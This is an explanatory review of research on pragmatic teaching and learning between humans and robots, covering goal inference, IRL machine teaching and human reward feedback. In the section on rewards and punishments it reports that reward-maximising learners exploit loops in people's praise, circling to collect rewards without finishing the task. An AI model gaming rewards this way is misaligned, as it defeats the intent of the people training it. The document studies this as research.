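In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) trained both the teacher and the learner. Suppose a green block and a red block lie close together, with a blue one further away, and the teacher wants to show "blue next to green". The teacher can make the goal clear by moving the green block to the blue one. Moving the blue block to the green one would also put it near red, so the learner could not tell which neighbour mattered.

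The main task uses simulated robot arms, three blocks and 35 goals, including stacks and pyramids. The teacher and the learner both use goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, which trains a single policy by trial and error to reach any goal it is given. An ordinary teacher is trained only to reach the goal. A teacher trained to inform also infers the goal from its own movements after each success. It applies Bayes' rule, using its own policy as the model of how someone pursues each goal, and earns an extra point if the inference is right.

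The learner then watches demonstrations and uses its own policy to infer their goals in the same way. The teacher confirms or rejects each inference. The learner adds the demonstrations whose goals it inferred correctly to its training data and practises the goals it has inferred. A pragmatic learner earns an extra point whenever it can infer the goal of its own successful movements.

The extra reward made demonstrations much clearer. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues set up 500 situations in which one arrangement of blocks could satisfy two goals, and asked each teacher to demonstrate each goal. The two demonstrations achieved the same goals 64% of the time for the ordinary teacher and 9% of the time for the teaching version. The next table shows the learners' results after 100 demonstrations per goal.

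| Teacher | Learner | Goals inferred correctly | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 31% | 50% |
| Teaching | Ordinary | 50% | 63% |
| Ordinary | Pragmatic | 61% | 85% |
| Teaching | Pragmatic | 69% | 89% |

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues multiply the two percentages to estimate how often a learner both understands a goal and reaches it. The product is 0.15 for the ordinary pair and 0.62 for the teaching and pragmatic pair. After 1,000 demonstrations per goal, the difference is smaller, at 0.70 and 0.82, so clear demonstrations matter most when there are few of them.

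"Pragmatic" means something different here than it does for the cooking robot. This learner changes its own behaviour so that its goals are easier to tell apart, then interprets the teacher as though the teacher were a copy of itself. It has no model of a teacher who is trying to inform it.

That difference explains why the pragmatic learner did far better even with an ordinary teacher, which at first seems to contradict Milli and Dragan. Their ranking assumes that a literal learner has an accurate model of a teacher who acts without regard to the learner. But after only 100 demonstrations, the ordinary learner was using its own half-trained policy as its model of the teacher. After 1,000, the two learners inferred an ordinary teacher's goals about equally well, at 75% and 76%.

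The same pattern appeared in a simpler task, in which an agent draws two coloured balls. Drawing orange then pink achieves two goals, while pink then orange achieves only the first. To demonstrate the first goal, the ordinary teacher used both orders, but the teaching version always drew pink then orange.

No people took part in either task. The block-stacking teacher and learner had the same kind of arm, network design and training method, so the learner's own policy was a reasonable guide to the teacher's, but it would be a much worse guide to a person's. Even the smallest number of demonstrations that worked was 3,500 (100 for each of 35 goals), and a human teacher would have had to confirm or correct the learner's interpretation of each one.

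### Why a person cannot stop a literal robot

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac return to explicit calculation and look for games that require little of it. In their example, a human and a robot take turns placing four blocks, and the human wants either a wide shape or a tall one. She places the first block, which gives the robot no information about which shape she wants, and the robot places the second on top of it, which fits both shapes. The wide shape then needs two more blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. She places the third block and the robot places the fourth. The team gains a point for each of the last two blocks that fits her shape and loses one for each that doesn't.

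A literal robot assumes that she builds as if she were alone. If she wants the wide shape, she should put the third block at the side. If she wants the tall one, she is equally likely to put it at the side or on top. Let b be the robot's belief in the wide shape before she moves. If she makes no errors, a block at the side changes this belief to

b × 1 / (b × 1 + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b / (1 + b)

When b is 0.3, the result is 0.46. The robot would put its own block at the side only if the result were above 0.5, so it puts the block on top and completes the tall shape. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and completes it with a block at the side, so she gets the tall shape either way.

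Being more careful doesn't help her. Without errors, she is twice as likely to choose the side if she wants the wide shape as if she wants the tall one. Errors can only reduce that ratio, so the robot's belief can't exceed 2b/(1 + b), which is below 0.5 whenever b is less than one third.

The same problem arises whenever every action that is best for one goal is also best for another. Belief in the first goal can rise higher if the other goal has more equally good actions. If the tall shape had allowed five equally good placements, a block at the side would have raised the belief from 0.3 to 0.68. If both goals allow the same placements, the belief does not change.

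However, the ceiling applies to a single choice. A second choice of the same kind would raise the belief from 0.46 to 0.63, so a literal robot's belief could still pass one half in a longer task. In this task, the robot's next block is the last.

### The chain from H0 to R3

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac remove the ceiling by having the robot reason through a chain of four modelled players:

1. H0 is a human who builds as if she were alone and chooses by the softmax rule.
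2. R1 is a literal robot that takes the human for H0, updates its belief, and usually chooses the reply with the higher expected score.
3. H2 is a human who expects to work with R1 and chooses the placement that will turn out best, given R1's likely replies.
4. R3 is a pragmatic robot that takes the human for H2, updates its belief, and chooses the best reply.

The designer runs R3 on the real machine. The other three exist only in its calculations.

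Suppose that b is 0.3 and R1 has a temperature of 1. If H2 puts her block at the side, R1's belief in the wide shape rises to 0.46, and it adds another block at the side 46% of the time. If she puts her block on top, R1 becomes certain of the tall shape and mistakenly adds another block on top only 12% of the time. The expected scores for the last two blocks are as follows.

| H2 wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
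|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.92 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.08 | 1.76 |

H2 therefore chooses the side for the wide shape and the top for the tall one. H0 had no preference between the two placements when she wanted the tall shape, but H2 prefers the top because it leaves R1 in no doubt about which shape she wants. If R3 expects H2 to make no errors, a block at the side raises its belief in the wide shape from 0.3 to 1. R3 then adds the second side block, and H2 gets the shape she wanted.

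The argument depends on R1 making occasional mistakes. If H2 placed a side block, a perfectly consistent R1 would add a top block, and if she placed a top block, it would add a side block. Both of her options would then produce the tall shape, so she would have no reason to prefer either.

How far R3's belief moves also depends on how careful it expects H2 to be. With R1's temperature still at 1, a block at the side raises R3's belief from 0.3 to 0.93 if H2 has a temperature of 0.2, but only to 0.49 if hers is 1. If R3 starts with a belief of 0.01, H2 gains very little from the clearer signal. At a temperature of 0.2, R3's belief would rise only to about 0.02, and it would pass 0.5 only if her temperature were below about 0.004. The result that she can get either shape from any starting belief therefore holds only for people who practically never err.

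### When one round of reasoning is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that H2 and R3 are an optimal pair in any *action-separable* game, in the limit where neither player makes errors. A game is action-separable if H2's best actions for each goal differ from her best actions for every other goal, and if the team can still earn as much after her signal as it would if the robot had known the goal from the start. R3 then learns the goal from one action, and the team earns that full amount. No pair of players can earn more, so neither H2 nor R3 could do better by changing strategy.

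The class is fairly narrow. The human needs at least as many actions as there are goals, so four moves on a grid could not distinguish the eight reward functions of the coloured-tile experiment in one step. The staples game also falls outside the class, because the human with θ = 0.49 must give up 0.02 in reward to send the mixed signal.

For games in this class, the algorithm needs very little computation. Once the robot knows how to reach each goal, the algorithm considers each combination of goal, human action and robot action, and the block game has only eight. The algorithm can detect that a game is outside the class, but it then returns no strategy. In some games, one action is best for several goals and so only partly narrows them down. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave these games to later work.

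Their tests are calculations of R1's and R3's beliefs in the block game. For a range of starting beliefs and temperatures, they plot how strongly each robot would believe in the wide shape after a block is placed at the side. R1's belief levels off at the ceiling, while R3's approaches certainty as the human's errors disappear. These plots confirm the mathematics. No people took part, and no robot placed any blocks. The calculations also do not measure how often either robot would be right about a person who did not behave as its model assumes. In *One Step to Alignment*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis with an earlier version of the result, Lazarski (2026) calls the robot "corrigible by design", meaning open to correction.

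### Control instead of accuracy

Milli and Dragan objected that a pragmatic robot does worse with people who are not teaching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer in a single paragraph that a pragmatic robot gives people more control over the outcome because it responds more to what they do, regardless of how accurate its model of them is.

In the block game, when b is 0.3, the literal robot builds the tall shape after either placement. A pragmatic robot that expects no errors builds the wide shape after a block at the side and the tall shape after a block on top, whether or not the human meant her choice as a signal.

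But the reply does not address the objection, which was about accuracy. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac do not test R3 on a human who builds as if she were alone, but their game is simple enough to work out what would happen. The table shows how often people would get the shape they want if 30% of them want the wide shape, the robot knows this, and nobody makes errors.

| Human | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
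|---|---|---|
| Teaches | 70% | 100% |
| Builds as if alone | 70% | 65% |

The pragmatic robot fails only when a person wants the tall shape but happens to put their block at the side. Half of the people who want the tall shape and build as if they were alone would do this, and the robot would be certain that they wanted the wide shape.

In this case the pragmatic robot does better if more than one person in seven teaches, far less than the 60% required in the lawn example. The required share rises steeply as the wide shape becomes rarer. If only 1% of people want it, the literal robot is right 99% of the time. The pragmatic robot is right about half the time with people who are not teaching, so about 98% of people would have to teach for it to do better overall. If more than a third of people want the wide shape, the two robots behave identically.

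As the argument from control points out, these averages hide whether people can avoid the robot's failures. The literal robot fails everyone who wants the wide shape, and they can do nothing about it. A person who wants the tall shape can avoid the pragmatic robot's failures by putting her block on top next time, but only if she realises that the robot treated her first placement as a message. The opening moves that Kumar and Steyvers recorded suggest that some people would choose the clearer placement without being told, but their players were helping one another and had ten rounds to get used to the game.

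The human in the block game also cannot use the most direct kind of control, removing a block or telling the robot to stop, but the player in the Minecraft game can. When Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant built the walls of a house too high, the player broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant inferred the right height and broke the rest. A wrong first interpretation does much less harm if people can correct a robot this easily.

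## Do people teach machines this way? Evidence from robots and from rewards

The people who demonstrated coloured tiles and jumpers believed another person would watch them. Someone who teaches a machine may have little idea how it learns, and may not expect it to infer her intentions. It helps to know what an ideal lesson would look like before judging how well people teach machines.

### The smallest set of demonstrations that settles the task

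In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2018) define the ideal lesson as the smallest set of demonstrations that lets an IRL learner act as well as its teacher. The learner can do this with any reward function that leads to the same best policy as the teacher's. These functions form the policy's *behavioural equivalence class*, and the lesson is complete when the demonstrations have ruled out every reward function outside it.

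Each step of an expert's demonstration rules something out. If she takes action a in state s, then a must be at least as good as every alternative b. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as types of terrain, this gives the inequality

w·μ(s, a) ≥ w·μ(s, b)

Here w is the list of weights, and μ(s, a) is the expected discounted total of each feature if she takes action a in state s and then follows her usual policy.

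For example, suppose a woman loses 1 point for each step on pavement, g points for each step on gravel and m points for each step on mud. The learner has to infer g and m. If the woman crosses one square of gravel when she could have crossed three squares of pavement, g is at most 3. Suppose her best routes from all parts of the map imply four such limits, and she can start a demonstration at any of four gates.

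| Starting point | What her best route reveals |
|---|---|
| North gate | g ≥ 2, g ≤ 3, m ≥ 5 |
| East gate | g ≤ 3, m ≤ 7 |
| South gate | g ≥ 2 |
| West gate | Nothing |

Choosing the fewest demonstrations that reveal all four limits is a *set cover* problem, which means finding the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. Trying every combination would take too long on a large map, so Brown and Niekum use a greedy algorithm. It first discards any limit that follows from the others, such as m ≥ 4. Then it repeatedly picks the demonstration that reveals the most limits still missing. Here it picks the north gate and then the east gate.

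An earlier algorithm, from *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012), instead picks the demonstration that eliminates the largest share of the possible weights. It can stop too early. If the demonstrations include two equally good actions on the same square, the remaining weights must make those actions exactly equal. Such weights form a flat slice with no volume, so the algorithm finds nothing left to eliminate and stops. Brown and Niekum compared the two algorithms on 20 random grids. The earlier one took almost three hours to choose about 8 steps, and the learner then picked a wrong action on 19% of squares. Set cover took one second to choose about 17 steps, and the learner was wrong on fewer than 1% of squares.

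In both algorithms, the teacher shows the learner only the best route and conveys information only by choosing where to start. The people in the coloured-tile experiment had a fixed start and conveyed information by taking detours.

### Eighty people choose where to start

Cakmak and Lopes used their algorithm to judge how well untrained people make this choice. They recruited 80 people through Mechanical Turk and told them they were teaching a robot to find its way on another planet. When a person clicked on a square of the map, the web page drew the best route from there, which the person could send to the robot as a demonstration. The teacher who trained the best learner with the fewest examples would win $4, sixteen times the basic payment.

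Half of the participants read only that they should choose the most informative paths. The other half also read advice, the same for every task, that a good path shows the robot all types of terrain and what to do where several routes are almost equally attractive.

Each person taught one of four tasks. The table shows how many people chose an optimal set of demonstrations, and what share of the possible reward weights the average person's demonstrations did not rule out.

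| Task | Optimal, no advice | Optimal, with advice | Left open, no advice | Left open, with advice | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two terrains use equal energy | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| One terrain uses ten times the energy | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Two equal treasures | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| One treasure worth twice the other | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.03 |

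Without advice, only 5 of 40 people taught optimally. At least some of them had worked out why their choice was good, such as the person who wrote "I tried to involve as many crossroads as possible". With advice, 17 of 40 did. The advice reduced the share left open in every task, though with ten people in each group, the reduction was statistically significant only for the task with the costly terrain. (Cakmak and Lopes' text names the task with equal treasures instead, but their own test results contradict it.)

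Many of the others made mistakes that would be reasonable with a different learner. Some sent the longest route, apparently assuming that a longer lesson must contain more information. Some started very close to the goal, where few decisions remained, and some tried to include obstacles. These people wanted to inform the robot but did not know what information an IRL learner can use.

Five out of 40 is low, but the standard was harsh. Even without advice, the average person ruled out between 46% and 77% of the possible weights, depending on the task. The study had no comparison group who chose routes without trying to teach, so we can't tell how much trying to teach improved people's choices. People also couldn't adapt to what the robot had learned, because they never saw it.

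The results also matter for a learner that Brown and Niekum built to take advantage of good teaching. It scores each candidate reward function on whether the demonstrations are optimal under it and whether they are about as informative as the best set of the same size would be. A setting λ controls the weight of the second criterion, and when λ is zero the method is ordinary Bayesian IRL. In a simulated ball-sorting task, this learner needed fewer demonstrations than ordinary Bayesian IRL did, but the set-cover algorithm had chosen those demonstrations. Most of the unguided people in the planet study would not have taught as well as the learner assumes, so a high λ could have made its inferences worse, as Milli and Dragan found for another pragmatic robot.

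### Praise that a learner could exploit

People also teach by reacting to what a learner does, with praise or scolding, treats or shocks. A learner can interpret these reactions in at least two ways. A *reward-maximising* learner treats each reaction as a reward or penalty and tries to get the highest total. An *action-signalling* learner treats each reaction as the teacher's judgement of whether its last action was right, and uses Bayes' rule to infer which policy the teacher has in mind.

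The difference matters when the learner can return to where it started. Suppose a dog must walk from the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid, up the left side and along the top, to a house in the top right corner. The other four squares are garden. The owner praises the dog for each correct step (+0.5), scolds it for each step into or within the garden (−0.5), praises it for leaving the garden, and gives it a treat for entering the house (+1). The day ends when the dog enters the house or has taken ten steps.

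| Route | Steps | Feedback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the house | 4 | 3 praises, 1 treat | 2.5 |
| Once round through the garden, then to the house | 10 | 7 praises, 2 scoldings, 1 treat | 3.5 |

The loop alone earns four praises and two scoldings, a net gain of 1 point. If the day had no limit, a reward-maximising dog that cared enough about later rewards would do best to keep circling and never enter the house. An action-signalling dog would not keep circling, because it would take the two scoldings to mean that the garden is wrong. To teach a reward-maximising dog, the owner could reward it only for entering the house, or double the penalty for the garden so that the loop earns nothing.

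Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, used this grid to find out which kind of learner people have in mind. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, extended the work to three sets of experiments with more than 700 participants in all.

In the first experiment, 39 people reacted to 24 single steps, each by a different virtual dog. Thirty-six of them gave reactions that contained at least one loop that a reward-maximising dog could exploit, and the loop through the garden earned an average of 1.20 points. Thirty-five of the 39 said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback, so they did not simply think that dogs ignore future rewards.

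One group of 15 people judged individual actions, rewarding correct steps and punishing incorrect ones. Another group of 16 tended to reward any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. A reward-maximising dog could exploit the second pattern by walking back and forth. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people may have been teaching "stay on the path" as a first lesson, or relying on the dog to understand that path squares are alike.

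Perhaps people use spoken feedback as comments and physical feedback as reward. To test this, Ho and colleagues gave 40 people a scale with only physical reactions, from a shock to a biscuit, and another 40 a scale with only spoken ones. Exploitable loops appeared in the feedback of 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second. *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* reports related experiments, which found that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one.

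In the second set of experiments, people trained one dog whose improvement followed a fixed script. They gradually reduced their rewards as the dog improved. After it had behaved perfectly for seven straight days, the loop through the garden no longer earned a clearly positive total reward, but people still rewarded correct steps along the path.

The last set of experiments is the closest to teaching a real machine, because the learners were algorithms that changed their behaviour in response to feedback. Each of the three experiments assigned 180 people to one of six algorithms, four reward-maximising and two action-signalling. Participants trained their learner for ten game days and expected a bonus based on how well it then did alone. In two experiments the learner looked like a dog, and in the third it looked like a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without stepping on a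 white carpet.

People taught the action-signalling learners the whole task. The reward-maximising learners generally learned to stay on the path, but many kept collecting praise there instead of finishing. These learners were capable of learning the whole task, since a simulated teacher who rewarded only the final step and punished mistakes could train all six algorithms.

People also did not adapt when their method failed. They did not reduce the rewards for intermediate steps any more for reward-maximising learners than for other learners. In one experiment, they gave slightly larger rewards to the algorithms that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting those rewards.

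Participants knew that the dogs and the boy were virtual, but Ho and colleagues did not describe any of the learners as robots or AI. People might design incentives more carefully for a learner they think of as a program. However, Ho and colleagues note that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create exploitable loops by mistake.

These results also limit Milli and Dragan's argument for literal interpretation, which holds only if teaching does a literal robot no harm. Detours across safe tiles seem harmless to such a robot, but the way people naturally give rewards leads a literal learner into a loop.

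### Feedback that depends on how good the learner already is

People reduced their rewards for a dog that had mastered the path, perhaps because they were tired. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested another explanation, that people judge an action against what the learner usually does.

They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing any green squares. Each person read that their dog was bad, alright or good at the task, and saw examples. A bad dog walked straight across the green, an alright dog took an unnecessarily long way round, and a good dog took the shortest route around it. Each dog behaved as described for two rounds, but in the third round every dog took the alright route. On a scale from −50 to 50, the average feedback for the first step of that route was +10 for a dog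 that had been bad, −18 for one that had been alright and −11 for one that had been good.

The same step therefore earned praise from some people and scolding from others, depending on the dog's history. MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the *advantage function*,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a and then behaves as usual, and V(s) is the total it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. Suppose that the bad, alright and good routes are worth 1, 2 and 3. The alright route then has an advantage of +1 for a dog that always takes the bad route and −1 for a dog that always takes the good one.

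The advantage is zero for a dog that always takes the alright route, but people gave that dog the lowest average score. They may have lost patience after two rounds of training without improvement. The advantage function explains why feedback changes sign as the learner improves, but it doesn't fully explain how people react.

COACH, the algorithm MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, treats each piece of feedback as an estimate of the advantage. Feedback makes the learner's recent actions more likely if it is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to its size. If the feedback matches the advantage, the learner's policy converges to one that no small change can improve. The trainer can also stop praising a habit once the learner has it, because silence leaves the policy unchanged.

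A trainer used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. An earlier algorithm, TAMER, learned only the three simpler ones. TAMER treats feedback as a fixed score for an action, regardless of the learner's current skill. In one test, the trainer first gave the robot many rapid rewards for staying still when it saw a ball, and later only a single reward. TAMER treated the smaller amount as a lower score for staying, so the robot drove off.

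The trainer was a co-author of the paper and knew what the algorithm needed. The demonstration shows how well COACH works with suitable feedback, but the evidence that ordinary people give such feedback comes from the virtual dog experiment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to learn from raw pixels in Minecraft.

### Teachers respond to a robot that seems to learn

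People can judge a learner's skill only from what they see it do. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 papers on people teaching robots. For each paper, they compared when the robot updated what it had learned with when it appeared to the teacher to update. They did not aim for a complete survey and report no sample sizes, so their review is better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens.

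In three of the papers, the robots followed scripts or replayed movements and did not learn from the teaching. But they looked in the right direction or responded at the right moment, and people taught them as if they were learning. Across these studies, teachers modified their demonstrations, exaggerated actions and adjusted their timing, much as the parent does with the shoelaces. So people do produce belief-directed demonstrations for robots, at least when a robot gives signs of following along, but they plan them around what the robot appears to believe.

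A 2023 study by Hou and colleagues, described in the review, shows that such signs can be useful. In both conditions, the robot learned only after it had received all the demonstrations, but in one it moved to a new position between demonstrations and in the other it stayed where it was. People whose robot moved placed more importance on giving varied demonstrations.

People tend to teach less well when they can't see any progress. In another study in the review, people who had to give all their demonstrations before the robot started learning often repeated themselves. They also reported a higher mental workload than people whose robot learned along the way and asked for particular examples. Bıyık and colleagues found a related problem with IRL, where demonstrations alone gave their robot too little variety. The robot did better when it could then ask people which of its behaviours they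 preferred. Dallas and colleagues conclude that the timing of people's input matters more than the amount.

### Telling intent from clumsiness and misunderstanding

Suppose a person demonstrates a task to a robot and her movement includes an odd loop. She may have made the loop to inform the robot, because the joystick was hard to control, or because she misunderstood what the robot would learn from it. An engineer can treat the loop as noise if the joystick caused it, but not if she meant it to inform the robot. If she misunderstood the robot, a model of her behavior has to use the learner she imagined instead of the real one.

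Some of the experiments can rule out clumsiness. In Cakmak and Lopes' study, the web page drew the route, so people could make mistakes only in choosing where to start. In the coloured-tile experiment, the Do and Show groups used the same controls, so awkward controls cannot explain why only the Show group kept retracing their steps. Clumsiness is harder to rule out with a physical robot arm, which may be tiring to move as well as imprecise. Dallas and colleagues warn that demonstrations get worse when teaching feels unintuitive or taxing, and the result could be mistaken for a deliberate signal.

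Misunderstanding is harder to separate from intent, because people who misunderstand a learner may be trying hard to inform it. This may have been true of the people who sent the robot the longest route and those who kept praising a dog that was walking in circles. One way to find out is to tell people what the learner can use. In Cakmak and Lopes' study, a few sentences of advice more than tripled the number of optimal teachers, which suggests that many people meant to inform the robot but misunderstood it. More than half of those who read the advice still did not teach optimally.

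None of these studies varies all three causes with a physical robot. A study that did could give three groups of people the same robot arm and the same task. One group would only do the task, another would teach the robot, and the third would teach it after learning how it interprets demonstrations. Clumsy movements should be about equally common in all three groups. Movements meant to inform should appear only in the two teaching groups, and those based on a misunderstanding should be rarer in the third group than in the second.
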